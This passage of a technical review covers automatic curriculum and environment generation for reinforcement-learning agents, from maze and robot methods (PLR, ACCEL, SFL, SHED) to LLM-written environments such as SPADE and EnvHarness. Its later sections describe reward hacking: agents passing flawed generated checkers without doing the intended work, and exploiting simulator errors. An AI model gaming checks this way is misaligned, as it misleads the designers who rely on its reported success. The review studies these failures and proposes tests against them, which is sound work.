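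This led Jiang and colleagues to robust PLR, where the student still plays each new random level so that the program can score it, but trains only on replayed levels. Although this halved the number of training updates, robust PLR's students clearly outperformed ordinary PLR's on copies of Formula 1 tracks. In the mazes, they also did better when both had the same number of updates.

On the same tracks, PAIRED's students did worse than those trained by domain randomisation. REPAIRED, which adds replay buffers to PAIRED, recovered much of the lost performance but not all. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level. If so, random search would find high-regret levels quickly and could adapt to the student's progress faster than a network that changes by small updates. They expect random search to do worse where levels are more complex. PLR can also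 replay only the kinds of level that its random source produces.

### Estimating regret when the best return is unknown

PLR has no second agent to compare with the student. Its estimates use the student's value network instead, which predicts from each observation o the return V(o) that the student will get from there on. After each step, the prediction error is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward at that step. Positive value loss adds up the later errors, discounts them by γ and a second factor λ, and counts only positive totals. T is the length of the episode:

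PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is simply the return the student got minus the return it predicted, so the score is high when the student does better than expected. The maximum Monte Carlo estimate, MaxMC, compares the prediction with the highest return the student has ever had on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

Jiang and colleagues introduced positive value loss and MaxMC because PLR's original score, the average absolute prediction error, does not generally correspond to regret. Positive value loss still depends heavily on the current policy. MaxMC reduces that dependence by using the highest return the agent has achieved so far in each environment.

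Suppose the random source now produces maze M. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the student's prediction stays the same throughout each attempt. The table shows what happens to M in a buffer that uses MaxMC. The last two rows are alternatives.

| Stage | Student's four attempts | Best return so far | Predicted return | MaxMC score | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drawn | goal at step 200, three failures | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
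| Replayed after some training | goal at steps 100 and 140, two failures | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Mastered, prediction accurate | goal at step 50 every time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered, prediction too low | goal at step 50 every time | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0 |

When M first appears, the MaxMC estimate of its regret is less than a third of the true value because the student has not yet reached the goal as quickly as possible. Positive value loss is even lower, averaging 0.05 over the four attempts, with 0.21 in the successful one and 0 in each of the three failures. If the student had failed all four times with a predicted return near zero, both scores would have been about zero, as they would be for an environment whose goal is walled in.

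The case in the last row is worse for training. The student sees only a 5-by-5 patch, so its predictions may stay too low even in a maze it always solves. If this happens in M, its score stays at 0.27, higher than when the student could barely solve it, and M remains in the buffer.

### What the estimates select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether this happens in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator where a wheeled robot must cross an 11-by-11-metre map to reach a goal. The robot senses walls with a laser scanner with a 6-metre range and sets its forward and turning speeds. In a version with four robots, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation.

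To find out why, they took the best student that PLR had trained with MaxMC in the single-robot version. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with how often the student solved it. MaxMC was uncorrelated with learnability, p(1 − p), and slightly correlated with the success rate p. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the student had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones.

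The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence than these correlations, which come from one student in one simulator. The figures below are averages over training and three runs.

| Levels | Mean learnability (at most 0.25) | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
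| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All random levels sampled by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers had a learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, hardly more than levels drawn at random. Their higher success rates suggest that scoring removes many levels the student can't solve but keeps the ones it has mastered. That would help somewhat, and may partly explain why PLR beat domain randomisation in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but a regret-maximising generator shouldn't keep mastered levels.

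Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to poor value prediction, as in the last row of the maze example. To test whether the estimate or regret itself was at fault, they had a selector choose only from solvable levels using the score 1 − p, which is close to true regret when success matters much more than speed. This worked as well as selecting by learnability. The result is consistent with the theory in JaxNav, but the test required knowing which levels are solvable. When the same selector could choose from all levels, its selection filled up with unsolvable ones and its students did poorly. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL also improved their students, which again suggests that the estimate was at fault.

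A designer who uses PLR can run the same check with little compute. Every few hours, the current student plays a few hundred levels from the buffer without training. If it solves nearly all of them, most of the training is being wasted on levels it can already solve.

### ACCEL, which edits levels that score well

ACCEL adds an editing step to PLR, so that it can build up the long walls and corridors that random drawing rarely produces.

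1. The program fills a buffer with random levels and replays them by score, as PLR does.
2. After the student has played a replayed level, the program copies the level and makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. Rutherford and colleagues made 5 changes at a time in JaxNav and 20 in the mazes.
3. The student plays the edited copy, and the program scores it.
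4. The copy joins the buffer if its score is high enough, and may later undergo editing itself.

Suppose an edit to a copy of maze M blocks a gap and lengthens the shortest route from 50 steps to 80. If the student now succeeds only sometimes, the copy scores well, and the next edit starts from that copy. If the edit seals off the goal, the student never gets a reward, so the copy scores about zero and the program drops it. ACCEL can build a long wall tile by tile this way, as long as the half-finished walls also score well.

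That condition depends on the score. When ACCEL used MaxMC, its students solved an average of 97% of the levels in its buffer. Rutherford and colleagues observed that ACCEL's JaxNav levels tended to have more walls than those of any other method, since edits can keep adding them, but required little complicated turning. The typical failure is therefore that the wall count rises while the success rate stays near 100%. Edits can also lead away from the situations the student will meet in use, as they did in Garcin and colleagues' grid of moss and lava. Comparing edited levels with a few dozen real cases during training would reveal this.

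Scoring takes extra time when the student doesn't train on the levels it scores. The table shows how many minutes Rutherford and colleagues' training runs took on one graphics processor.

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 42 | 28 |
| PLR | 42 | 29 |
| ACCEL | 42 | 29 |
| SFL | 46 | 29 |
| Robust PLR | 84 | 39 |
| Robust ACCEL | 98 | 34 |

The robust version of ACCEL doesn't train on the random levels or the edited copies, so it uses only about a third of its experience for updates. This matters little when a run takes an hour and a half, but with a simulator a hundred times slower, the designer would need good evidence that the robust version is worth using.

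### SFL, which selects by learnability

Sampling For Learnability (SFL), Rutherford and colleagues' method, counts successes instead of using value predictions. These are its steps with the settings used for one robot in JaxNav.

1. The program draws 5,000 random levels.
2. The current student plays each of them for 2,000 steps without training, starting again whenever an episode ends. The share of episodes that end in success is p.
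3. The program keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. The student trains on levels from this set for 50 updates.
5. The program discards the set and starts again.

If success earns 1 and failure 0, learnability and regret compare as follows on a level that some policy can always solve.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
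| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rutherford and colleagues justify the product p(1 − p) by interpreting p as the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Maze M would have a learnability of 0.19 if the student solved it once in four attempts, 0.25 if it solved it twice, and 0 once the student had mastered it. These values don't depend on the value network's predictions.

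The exact shape of the score seems to matter less than excluding levels the agent always or never solves. Scoring all other levels equally still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals, though by a smaller margin than p(1 − p). Moving the score's peak from a success rate of p = 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 gave poor results.

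Rutherford and colleagues compared the trained students by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels and measuring each student's success on the levels where it did worst. On one-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar averages over the whole set, but SFL's students did better on their worst levels. SFL's students also did better on their worst levels in the mazes, although most methods were about equal on hand-designed tests. With four robots, SFL was clearly ahead, and in XLand-Minigrid it beat PLR and domain randomisation. In mazes with at most 30 walls, the method of choosing levels made little difference.

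These gains rely on very fast simulation. Each refresh of the set takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 training updates that follow use only about 6.6 million. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and playing without training takes little compute. In a simulator running at 10,000 steps a second, one refresh would take about 17 minutes, and the 45 refreshes in a run of that length would take over 12 hours. Drawing fewer levels or refreshing less often saves time, but each made the students perform worse.

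SFL ignores levels the student has never solved, and can't distinguish them from unsolvable ones. The student has to learn to solve such levels by practising on others. If the student solves a level one time in ten on average, it will still fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and the program will then discard the level. When the selected set has a mean learnability far below 0.25, the random source is producing too few levels of suitable difficulty, and the designer should consider edits. Levels whose success rate stays near one half through many refreshes may depend on a guess, as the T-shaped mazes do.

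SFL also needs deterministic levels with a clear success or failure. For graded returns, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, but they did not test this. In a partly random environment, that variance would also be high on levels where returns differ only because of luck.

### Better estimates and cheaper generators since 2025

*TRACED* keeps the regret estimate and adds two terms. One is the error of a learned model that predicts the next state, which is high where the student has not yet learned how the environment behaves. The other, co-learnability, measures how much training on one level helps on others. In mazes and on two-legged walking, its students outperformed those of domain randomisation, robust PLR, ACCEL and two newer methods with half as many training updates. When the researchers removed each term in turn, they found that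 the prediction error caused most of the growth in difficulty, and that co-learnability helped only in combination with the regret estimate.

The extra term makes the score less dependent on the value network, which was the weak point in JaxNav. However, prediction errors are also high where the outcome is random. On a road with scattered black ice, a generator might keep choosing icy stretches after the student had learned all it could about them.

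The methods described so far assume that the program can produce unlimited levels. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) limits the designer to 50 training levels per student. Its method, SHED, again uses a learned generator but trains it over many students.

1. Before training, the program fixes 10 to 15 evaluation levels. The student's scores on them form a list that describes what it can do.
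2. The generator receives this list and chooses the settings of the next level.
3. The student trains on that level and then repeats the evaluation.
4. The generator's reward is the total improvement, minus a penalty when the improvement is uneven.
5. A diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, learns to predict how a given level will change a given list of scores. Its predictions supplement the real records on which the generator trains.
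6. After 50 levels, a new untrained student replaces the old one.

The penalty is a constant η times the standard deviation of the improvements divided by their average. With two evaluation levels and η = 0.1, improvements of 0.2 and 0.2 have no penalty and give the generator a reward of 0.4. Improvements of 0.5 and −0.1 have the same total, but the penalty of 0.1 × 2.12 reduces the reward to about 0.19. The ratio becomes very large when the average improvement is close to zero, so late in training, small random changes could dominate the generator's reward.

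Li and colleagues tested SHED on landing a simulated spacecraft, two-legged walking and mazes, with five runs each. Students trained with SHED did better on new levels than those trained with domain randomisation, PAIRED or ACCEL. Without the diffusion model, SHED only matched ACCEL in the landing task and the mazes, so the synthetic records account for much of the advantage. The comparison also puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because each student had 1,000 training updates, while ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000.

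Training SHED's generator took about 2,500 levels, and each later student needs 50. If another method needs 300 levels per student, SHED uses fewer levels in total only if it trains more than ten students. Those 50 levels don't include the evaluation levels, which the student has to play again after every training level. In a physical warehouse, those evaluation trials would also cost money.

The other limit is the number of parameters the generator must set. SHED's generator set three for the landing task and eight for the walker. For mazes, it chose difficulty levels for four features, and ChatGPT then generated a matching layout. Li and colleagues expect SHED to become less efficient when there are many parameters, in which case choosing them at random may scale better. SHED's evaluation levels also need checking, because students did significantly worse when most of those levels had unreasonable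 settings.

### Which procedure to use

Every comparison should include domain randomisation, because it requires the fewest resources and the regret-based methods did not always outperform it. The table is for designers who have already tried it and found that the student performs too poorly on held-out cases.

| Level space | Budget | Procedure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws often give useful levels, and each attempt clearly succeeds or fails | Millions of spare simulation steps | SFL | Learnability of the selected levels far below 0.25, or success rates stuck near one half |
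| Random draws often give useful levels, but returns are graded | Little more than domain randomisation needs; about twice the time for the robust version | PLR, or robust PLR if the worst case matters most | The student solves nearly every level in the buffer |
| Useful levels are too rare to find at random, but small edits usually leave a level valid | As for PLR, plus time to play the edited copies | ACCEL, scored by learnability where attempts succeed or fail | Levels grow more cluttered while success stays near 100%, or they look less and less like real cases |
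| Neither random draws nor edits give enough useful levels | Two agents and a generator to train, with time for tuning | PAIRED with an entropy bonus and behavioural cloning | Levels look alike, or become simpler while only the second agent succeeds |
| A handful of free parameters, and each training level is expensive | About 2,500 levels once, then 50 per student | SHED, if there will be many students | Scores on the evaluation levels stop improving, or some of those levels are unsolvable |

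## Generating environments for language-model agents

The procedures for mazes and robots choose settings within an existing simulator, but language-model agents often have no such simulator. These agents read and write text, and act by calling tools such as a search box, a database or a command line. Their test environment is whatever websites, codebases and customer requests users bring to them, which nobody can list beforehand. Training on the real systems is seldom practical. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, cite the cost, the safety risks, the private data involved and the difficulty of reproducing a real situation. Designers therefore train agents on simulated copies, and several recent systems use a language model to write these copies.

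### What these environments contain

An environment here is a program with one or more tasks, a state that changes as the agent acts, and a checker that decides whether the agent has completed the tasks. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that simulates a bank. Its state records accounts, balances, invoices and cards, and the agent has eight tools for reading and changing them. The agent receives five instructions, one at a time: list the accounts, check a balance, transfer $1,000 from savings, pay an invoice and block a lost card. After each tool call, the checker tests a condition on the state, such as whether the last transfer was for $1,000 and between the right accounts. When the condition holds, the next instruction appears. The agent earns the reward only by completing all five.

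Each program has a function that sets up the starting state and another that takes an action and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. Any environment a computer can simulate fits this form, so the level space is far larger than it was for the mazes. But the generator also writes the reward, which the designer previously wrote once and could check.

### How SPADE works

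SPADE uses one language model as both the writer, which produces environments, and the student, which plays them. In the version that trains on puzzle games, the cycle is as follows.

1. The writer receives a document drawn at random from 15,000 web pages and textbook passages on mathematics and science, a skill to exercise, and some earlier games with high regret. It writes a new game in Python.
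2. A program starts the game and tries a few actions. If the code crashes, the writer tries again, up to five times.
3. The writer reads the finished code and adds a hint of a few sentences, which may give the key idea but not the answer.
4. The student plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference between the two average returns is the hint-based regret, which helps determine the writer's reward.
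5. The student trains on its attempts without the hint. After four rounds of training, 24 new games replace the old ones.

The hinted student serves the same purpose as PAIRED's second agent but takes less compute. Each game gets 64 attempts without the hint over the four rounds and 16 with it, so the hints increase the number of attempts by only a quarter.

Both roles update the same model parameters. The student's update compares attempts at the same game by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from the game.

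Hint-based regret discourages the writer from producing trivial or unsolvable games. If the student averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the regret is 0.5. The regret is zero for both a trivial game (1 − 1) and an unsolvable one (0 − 0). Rewarding the writer for the student's failures would instead encourage unsolvable games.

### What the writer's reward favours

Liu and colleagues used a training reward with two parts. Regret, divided by 0.15 and limited to the range from 0 to 1, counts for 40%. The other 60% depends on the student's success rate without the hint. This part is highest when the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and falls steadily to zero at 0.15 and 0.85. The table shows the result for games that end in either success or failure.

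| Game | Success with hint | Success without hint | Regret | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable only with the hint | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The last two rows show how much this reward differs from regret, since the game with the highest regret gives the writer a smaller reward than a coin toss that teaches the student nothing. In practice the reward is closer to learnability, and shares its flaw of favouring games that depend on luck.

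The regret estimate is also noisy. If the student wins a game half the time and makes 16 attempts with a hint and 16 without, a useless hint will appear to raise the success rate by more than 0.15 almost one time in five, and the writer will get the full regret reward. When a useless hint appears to do harm, the program counts the regret as zero, so these errors don't cancel out. The signal can still be useful over many games, but the score of any single game is unreliable.

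Liu and colleagues prove that, at any equilibrium of an idealised version of this training, the student does as well as possible on every valid environment. If some regret remained, the writer would gain by producing only the environments with the highest regret, and the student would gain by learning to play them without the hint as it does with the hint. The proof assumes that a hint always enables the student to achieve the best possible return, and that the student can learn to play without the hint exactly as it does with one.

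Both assumptions can fail. For the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, measured regret was below zero for long stretches, which they attribute partly to misleading hints. The other assumption fails when the hint reveals something the student could not have found out, which can happen because the writer sees the game's code, including hidden facts, when it writes the hint. In one printed example, about probing an optical fibre, the hint reveals almost the whole pattern of probes, and the average return rises from 0 to 1. This is a good game to learn from if the student could have worked out the pattern, but if it could only have guessed, the regret will never fall, as in the T-shaped mazes. A designer can tell these cases apart by keeping a few high-regret games in training for much longer than four rounds.

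### Results and ablations

Liu and colleagues trained three open Qwen3 models on the puzzle games and tested them on eight benchmarks not used in training: two on competition mathematics, one on science questions, one on programming, and four on reasoning puzzles. They compared SPADE with training on a fixed pool of games that the same model had written beforehand, and with training on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments whose difficulty adjusts to the student. The table gives average scores.

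| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fixed pool | Hand-built environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE did best at every model size, but its lead over the hand-built environments was less than two points for the smaller models, and those environments produced better scores in competition mathematics. The largest model's scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on the four reasoning-puzzle benchmarks, which are the most similar to the training games, and 2.9 points on the other four.

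Liu and colleagues then changed parts of the system for the largest model.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different reward for the writer | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5, with documents | 53.0 |
| Model before training | 50.2 |
| No training of the writer and no memory | 40.5 |

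These are the scores of each variant's best checkpoint, chosen on the same eight benchmarks, so small differences mean little.

The alternative reward measures how far the student's average return on a game lies from its running average for that skill. When the running average is 0.5, games the student always or never solves get the top score, and games it solves half the time get zero. This reward still kept about 70% of SPADE's gain, more than the versions without the documents or the memory. The exact score therefore seems to matter less than what the writer reads before writing a game. None of the variants rewards the success rate alone, so it is unclear how much hint-based regret contributes.

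In the last row, the writer generated new games without any feedback. The games were still varied, but training on them left the model almost ten points worse than before. Liu and colleagues removed the writer's training and its memory together, so they can't say which mattered more. One possible cause is that the writer and the student share weights, so updates that serve only the student may make the writer worse at writing games.

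For agents that use tools, Liu and colleagues ran a version of SPADE whose writer reads program code and produces simulated services such as the bank. The largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The gain was largest where the benchmark's tasks looked most like the generated ones, but in the *EnvScaler* results, gains did not depend mainly on resemblance. SPADE's tool experiments don't include a comparison model trained in the same way on a fixed pool of environments, only scores published by other groups with different models and budgets. The results are good evidence that the environments taught something useful, but they can't show that the gains came from adapting the environments to the student.

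### Adapting environments that already exist

If a designer already has some working environments, a program can alter them instead of writing new ones. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of code between the student and an existing environment, leaving the environment's own program and checker unchanged. The paper illustrates three kinds of change with a household task, putting a clean mug on a desk in the text simulation ALFWorld.

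- A Stage changes the starting state by carrying out some actions first. It might put the mug in a drawer and close it, so that the student has to search. It could also clean the mug, which shortens the task.
- A Contract changes what the student can do or see, for instance by cutting each room description to two sentences.
- A Chain joins two tasks into one long episode. After placing the mug, the student might also have to heat a potato.

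A program called EnvRigger chooses Stages and Contracts to suit the student. It observes the student attempting a task several times, then writes a diagnosis of the student's weaknesses and code for a change that targets them. Because a change can make a task impossible, EnvRigger tests each one with new attempts before accepting it. If the student nearly always or never succeeds, EnvRigger revises the change or discards it. On 100 ALFWorld tasks, the share on which the student's success rate was between 0.4 and 0.6 rose from 6% to 80%.

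In most experiments, the student's weights were fixed. A program extracted short pieces of written advice, called skills, from the student's training attempts, and the student received relevant skills during the test. Huang and colleagues compared skills from the original environments, from environments written by an existing generator for each benchmark, and from the adapted environments. WebArena tasks take place on simulated websites, and SWE-bench Verified tasks involve fixing bugs in real open-source software. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

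| Benchmark | No skills | Original environments | Generated environments | Adapted environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.7 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| WebArena | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, main test | 47.7 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 300 environments | 47.7 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 54.8 |

In the main tests, generated environments that ignored the student's weaknesses were hardly better than the original real tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was 0.24 points, while repeated runs varied by about 2 points. With 300 environments of each kind, the generated ones did slightly worse.

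The adapted environments did better in every row. Their 2.7-point lead in the main SWE-bench test is only about as large as the variation between runs, but they led by 2.7 to 3.7 points with all four language models that Huang and colleagues tried, so chance is a less likely explanation. In the 300-environment comparison, EnvRigger prepared each batch for a student that already had the skills from earlier batches, while environments from the other two sources were not adapted to what the student had learned.

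There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the original environments and another on the adapted ones. In ALFWorld, adaptation raised success on familiar kinds of task from 81.4% to 87.9% but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds from 89.6% to 88.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. Huang and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on generated environments.

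Adaptation can also stop producing useful changes. By the third round on SWE-bench Verified, the student solved about a third of the training tasks on every attempt. Each change EnvRigger made to increase their difficulty either had no effect or made the task impossible, so the student learned nothing more from those tasks. At that point a designer needs new tasks, real or generated.

### How much other systems leave to the generator

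Several other recent systems fall between SPADE, whose writer controls nearly everything in an environment, and EnvRigger, which has no access to the reward. Liu and colleagues describe EvoEnv, in which one model also acts as both writer and student, but the code that computes the correct answers and scores the student's answers stays fixed during training. The writer aims for problems that the student solves 30% of the time and gets a bonus for novel ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 72.4 to 74.8 on eight benchmarks. Each problem takes a single answer, so this approach doesn't yet cover agents that act over many steps.

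From Trainee to Trainer is more restrictive. The partly trained student diagnoses its own failures and changes the parameters of a fixed generator, but writes no environment code. This is close to UED in the mazes, except that a language model chooses the settings.

Anchored Self-Play trains a model to repair software bugs it planted itself. To keep the planted bugs realistic, it mixes in known reference bugs and rewards the model for planting bugs that resemble them. Garcin and colleagues' results with moss and lava suggest that this is sensible, since their generators did harm when the generated levels drifted away from the real ones.

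If a designer already has a trustworthy checker but too few tasks, it makes sense to keep the checker fixed and generate only tasks. A system that writes the whole environment is worth its risks mainly when no usable environment exists.

### Broken and exploitable checkers

A generated checker may reject correct work, accept incorrect work, or reward the student before it has done anything. In SPADE's bank, the user asks the student to pay an invoice from the checking account, but the condition checks only the invoice number, so paying from savings would also count. The condition for the lost card requires only that the last change to a card was to block it, without specifying which card. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checkers sometimes miss such details and that their validation doesn't catch this.

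A support-desk environment from late in training has a different fault. Its first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets. The condition for completing it is that exactly two such tickets exist, whether or not the student looked for them. If the starting data contains two, any tool call completes the instruction.

Long programs can also contain hidden shortcuts. Liu and colleagues print a game from the start of training in which the player must secure ownership of a car shared with an elderly grandfather. Its 370 lines set up about 25 facts, including whether there is a will and what it says, but none of them affects the quickest solution, which is to ask the grandfather to transfer the title and then check the title. Both commands are among the seven listed at the start, so a script that tried all 49 ordered pairs would have found the shortcut in seconds.

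SPADE has several defences against this kind of reward hacking, where the student or the writer earns reward without doing the intended work. The writer's instructions forbid showing the answer or letting random guesses succeed often. In the games, only the reward at the final step counts, so the student can't collect partial rewards by repeating an easy action. For tool environments, a program rejects an environment if its conditions crash on the starting state under every random seed the program tries, and a language model screens out tasks that look impossible or already complete. These checks are not enough, as the bank and support desk examples show.

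Hint-based regret does not reliably expose a bad checker either. If a checker accepts everything, the student succeeds with or without the hint, and the writer correctly gets no reward. But if the checker accepts wrong work only in one obscure case, the writer, who has seen the code, may reveal the loophole in the hint. Regret is then high, and the writer gets a reward for a faulty environment.

Better tests are possible without much extra computation. SPADE instructs the writer to trace its own solution mentally, but doesn't run the solution during validation. If the writer supplied the solution as a list of tool calls, a program could test the checker in three ways.

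1. Before the student acts, every condition should be false.
2. Each step of the solution should make the matching condition true, in the right order.
3. When the program changes one detail of the solution, such as the account, the card or the amount, the matching condition should stay false.

The first test would catch a support desk that starts with two matching tickets, and the third would catch both faults in the bank. These tests can still reject a valid alternative solution that the writer didn't consider, so the designer should also read some episodes the checker marked as failures and some of the highest-scoring successes.

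Keeping a human-built checker, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids most of these problems, but it also keeps any faults in the original and doesn't guarantee that the altered environment behaves realistically. One of their Contracts silently corrupts files whenever the student edits them with the common command sed, so the student learned to use a Python script instead. That may be good practice, since careless use of sed can damage the indentation that Python code depends on, but the student learned it from damage that the Contract had added. Another Contract disabled the usual command for running tests, so the student learned a workaround for a fault that may be rare in real use. As with the black ice, the designer should compare how often such faults occur in training and in real logs.

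### Near-duplicates and the limits of the writer

Without the sampled documents, SPADE's writer converged on a single idea. Late in training, it produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor rules. A test for identical code would have missed the repetition because the layouts differed.

Liu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a batch contains. A network first turns each environment's text into a list of numbers, and a program compares every pair to produce a similarity matrix K for the n environments. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

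exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The diversity score is 1 for a batch of 24 identical environments and 2 for a batch with 12 copies each of two completely different environments. Batches of 24 from SPADE scored about 21 throughout training. Without the documents, the score began at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 around step 100 and fell back to about 2. The student's best checkpoint came at step 111, near that peak.

Fixed pools may do worse partly because their environments are too alike. On the same measure, a pre-written pool in these experiments scored 0.12 per environment in samples of 100, against 0.68 for SPADE. A designer who wants to test adaptation would therefore need to give both pools the same variety.

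A high score doesn't mean that the environments contain what matters in real use. The documents introduce new subjects, but the writer can only build what it understands and can express in code. SPADE's games stayed at about 320 lines and 13 hidden variables throughout training. They became harder in other ways. For example, the share of physics games that printed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The tool environments became slightly simpler in structure, with the average number of tools falling from 7.6 to 5.9. Even at the end of the games run, only 31% of environments had a student success rate between 20% and 80%.

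GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than SPADE's writer, but training on its fixed pool led to a lower score than training with SPADE. A more knowledgeable writer may still help if it also adapts to the student, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The designer can find what the writer leaves out by collecting failures from real use and checking whether each kind appears in the generated environments. For an agent that handles refunds, these might include an expired login, two customers with the same name, or a payment that goes through after the website reports an error. About one in five of SPADE's tool environments contained an obstacle such as a locked card or an unavailable employee. Someone still has to add the missing kinds, by hand or by giving the writer documents that describe them.

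### Worlds simulated by a neural network

A neural network can also replace the environment's code by predicting what the agent will see after each action. Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish networks that predict images, text or an internal representation. These networks are appealing because nobody has to write rules for things that are hard to program, such as how a crumpled bag moves.

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates worlds of this kind that an agent can move about in. Liu and colleagues report that SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, has learned new skills in such worlds. Other models set its tasks and assessed its success, so an error in any of them could have affected what it learned. Liu and colleagues also describe Imagined Autocurricula, which applies PLR inside a learned model. The method can rank the situations the model produces by how useful they are, but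 it has no access to the true rules because the model was trained on recorded data.

A language model can simulate the responses of the tools an agent uses. Simia trains agents this way without running any real tool code. Its models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 36 and 59 on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues warn that the simulating model may invent responses.

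Errors accumulate over an episode. If each response has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 50-step episode has a 61% chance of containing no errors. At 98% per step, the chance is 36%. Some errors, such as a slightly wrong product description, hardly matter, but others change the task, as when an order that the student cancelled reappears three steps later.

Training makes such errors more serious because the student will repeat whatever earns a reward. If the simulated shop sometimes grants a refund without an order number, the student may learn to ask for refunds without one. A generator that scores environments by learnability can make this worse, because it may favour environments whose responses vary at random.

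Huang and colleagues used GenEnv as the source of generated environments in their ALFWorld test. GenEnv uses a language model to simulate both the world's responses and the success signal. Skills from GenEnv scored 62.6%, against 62.4% for skills from the original environments. Huang and colleagues think the difference was small because the extra practice did not address the student's weaknesses. They also criticise GenEnv more generally for inventing responses and judging success unreliably, but the comparison doesn't show how much those errors affected the score. GenEnv used less than a third as many tokens as EnvHarness, which matters when the real environment is slow or expensive.

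A designer can measure these errors before training by feeding the network the actions from recorded episodes of the real system and comparing its responses with the recorded ones. The comparison should cover entire episodes, since single-step accuracy won't reveal a cancelled order that reappears later. But this test can miss errors that appear only when the student does something new. During training, the designer should also replay some of the student's successful episodes in the real system or an exact copy of it. If many of them fail there, the student is exploiting the network's errors.

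For most office and software tasks, ordinary code is the safer choice. In a database, a cancelled order stays cancelled, and when a coded environment contains a mistake, the designer can reproduce it and fix it. Learned models are easier to justify when the important behaviour is visual or physical and nobody can write it down accurately.

### When existing tasks are enough

Some language-model agents meet the general test for working in a known environment. Suppose an agent only has to convert invoices in 40 fixed layouts into entries in one database, and a test suite checks every field. The designer can train and test the agent on all 40 layouts. Generating new layouts would add work and could introduce incorrect checkers, with no benefit until a supplier changes its layout.

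Enough recorded real tasks can also make generation unnecessary. A company with 20,000 past support requests already has realistic wording and mistakes, in roughly the right frequencies. But the transcripts contain only the responses to what a human employee did. To turn the requests into environments, the designer also needs a way to check results and a copy of the company's database that a program can restore to its state before each request. Building these once may take less effort than validating thousands of generated services.

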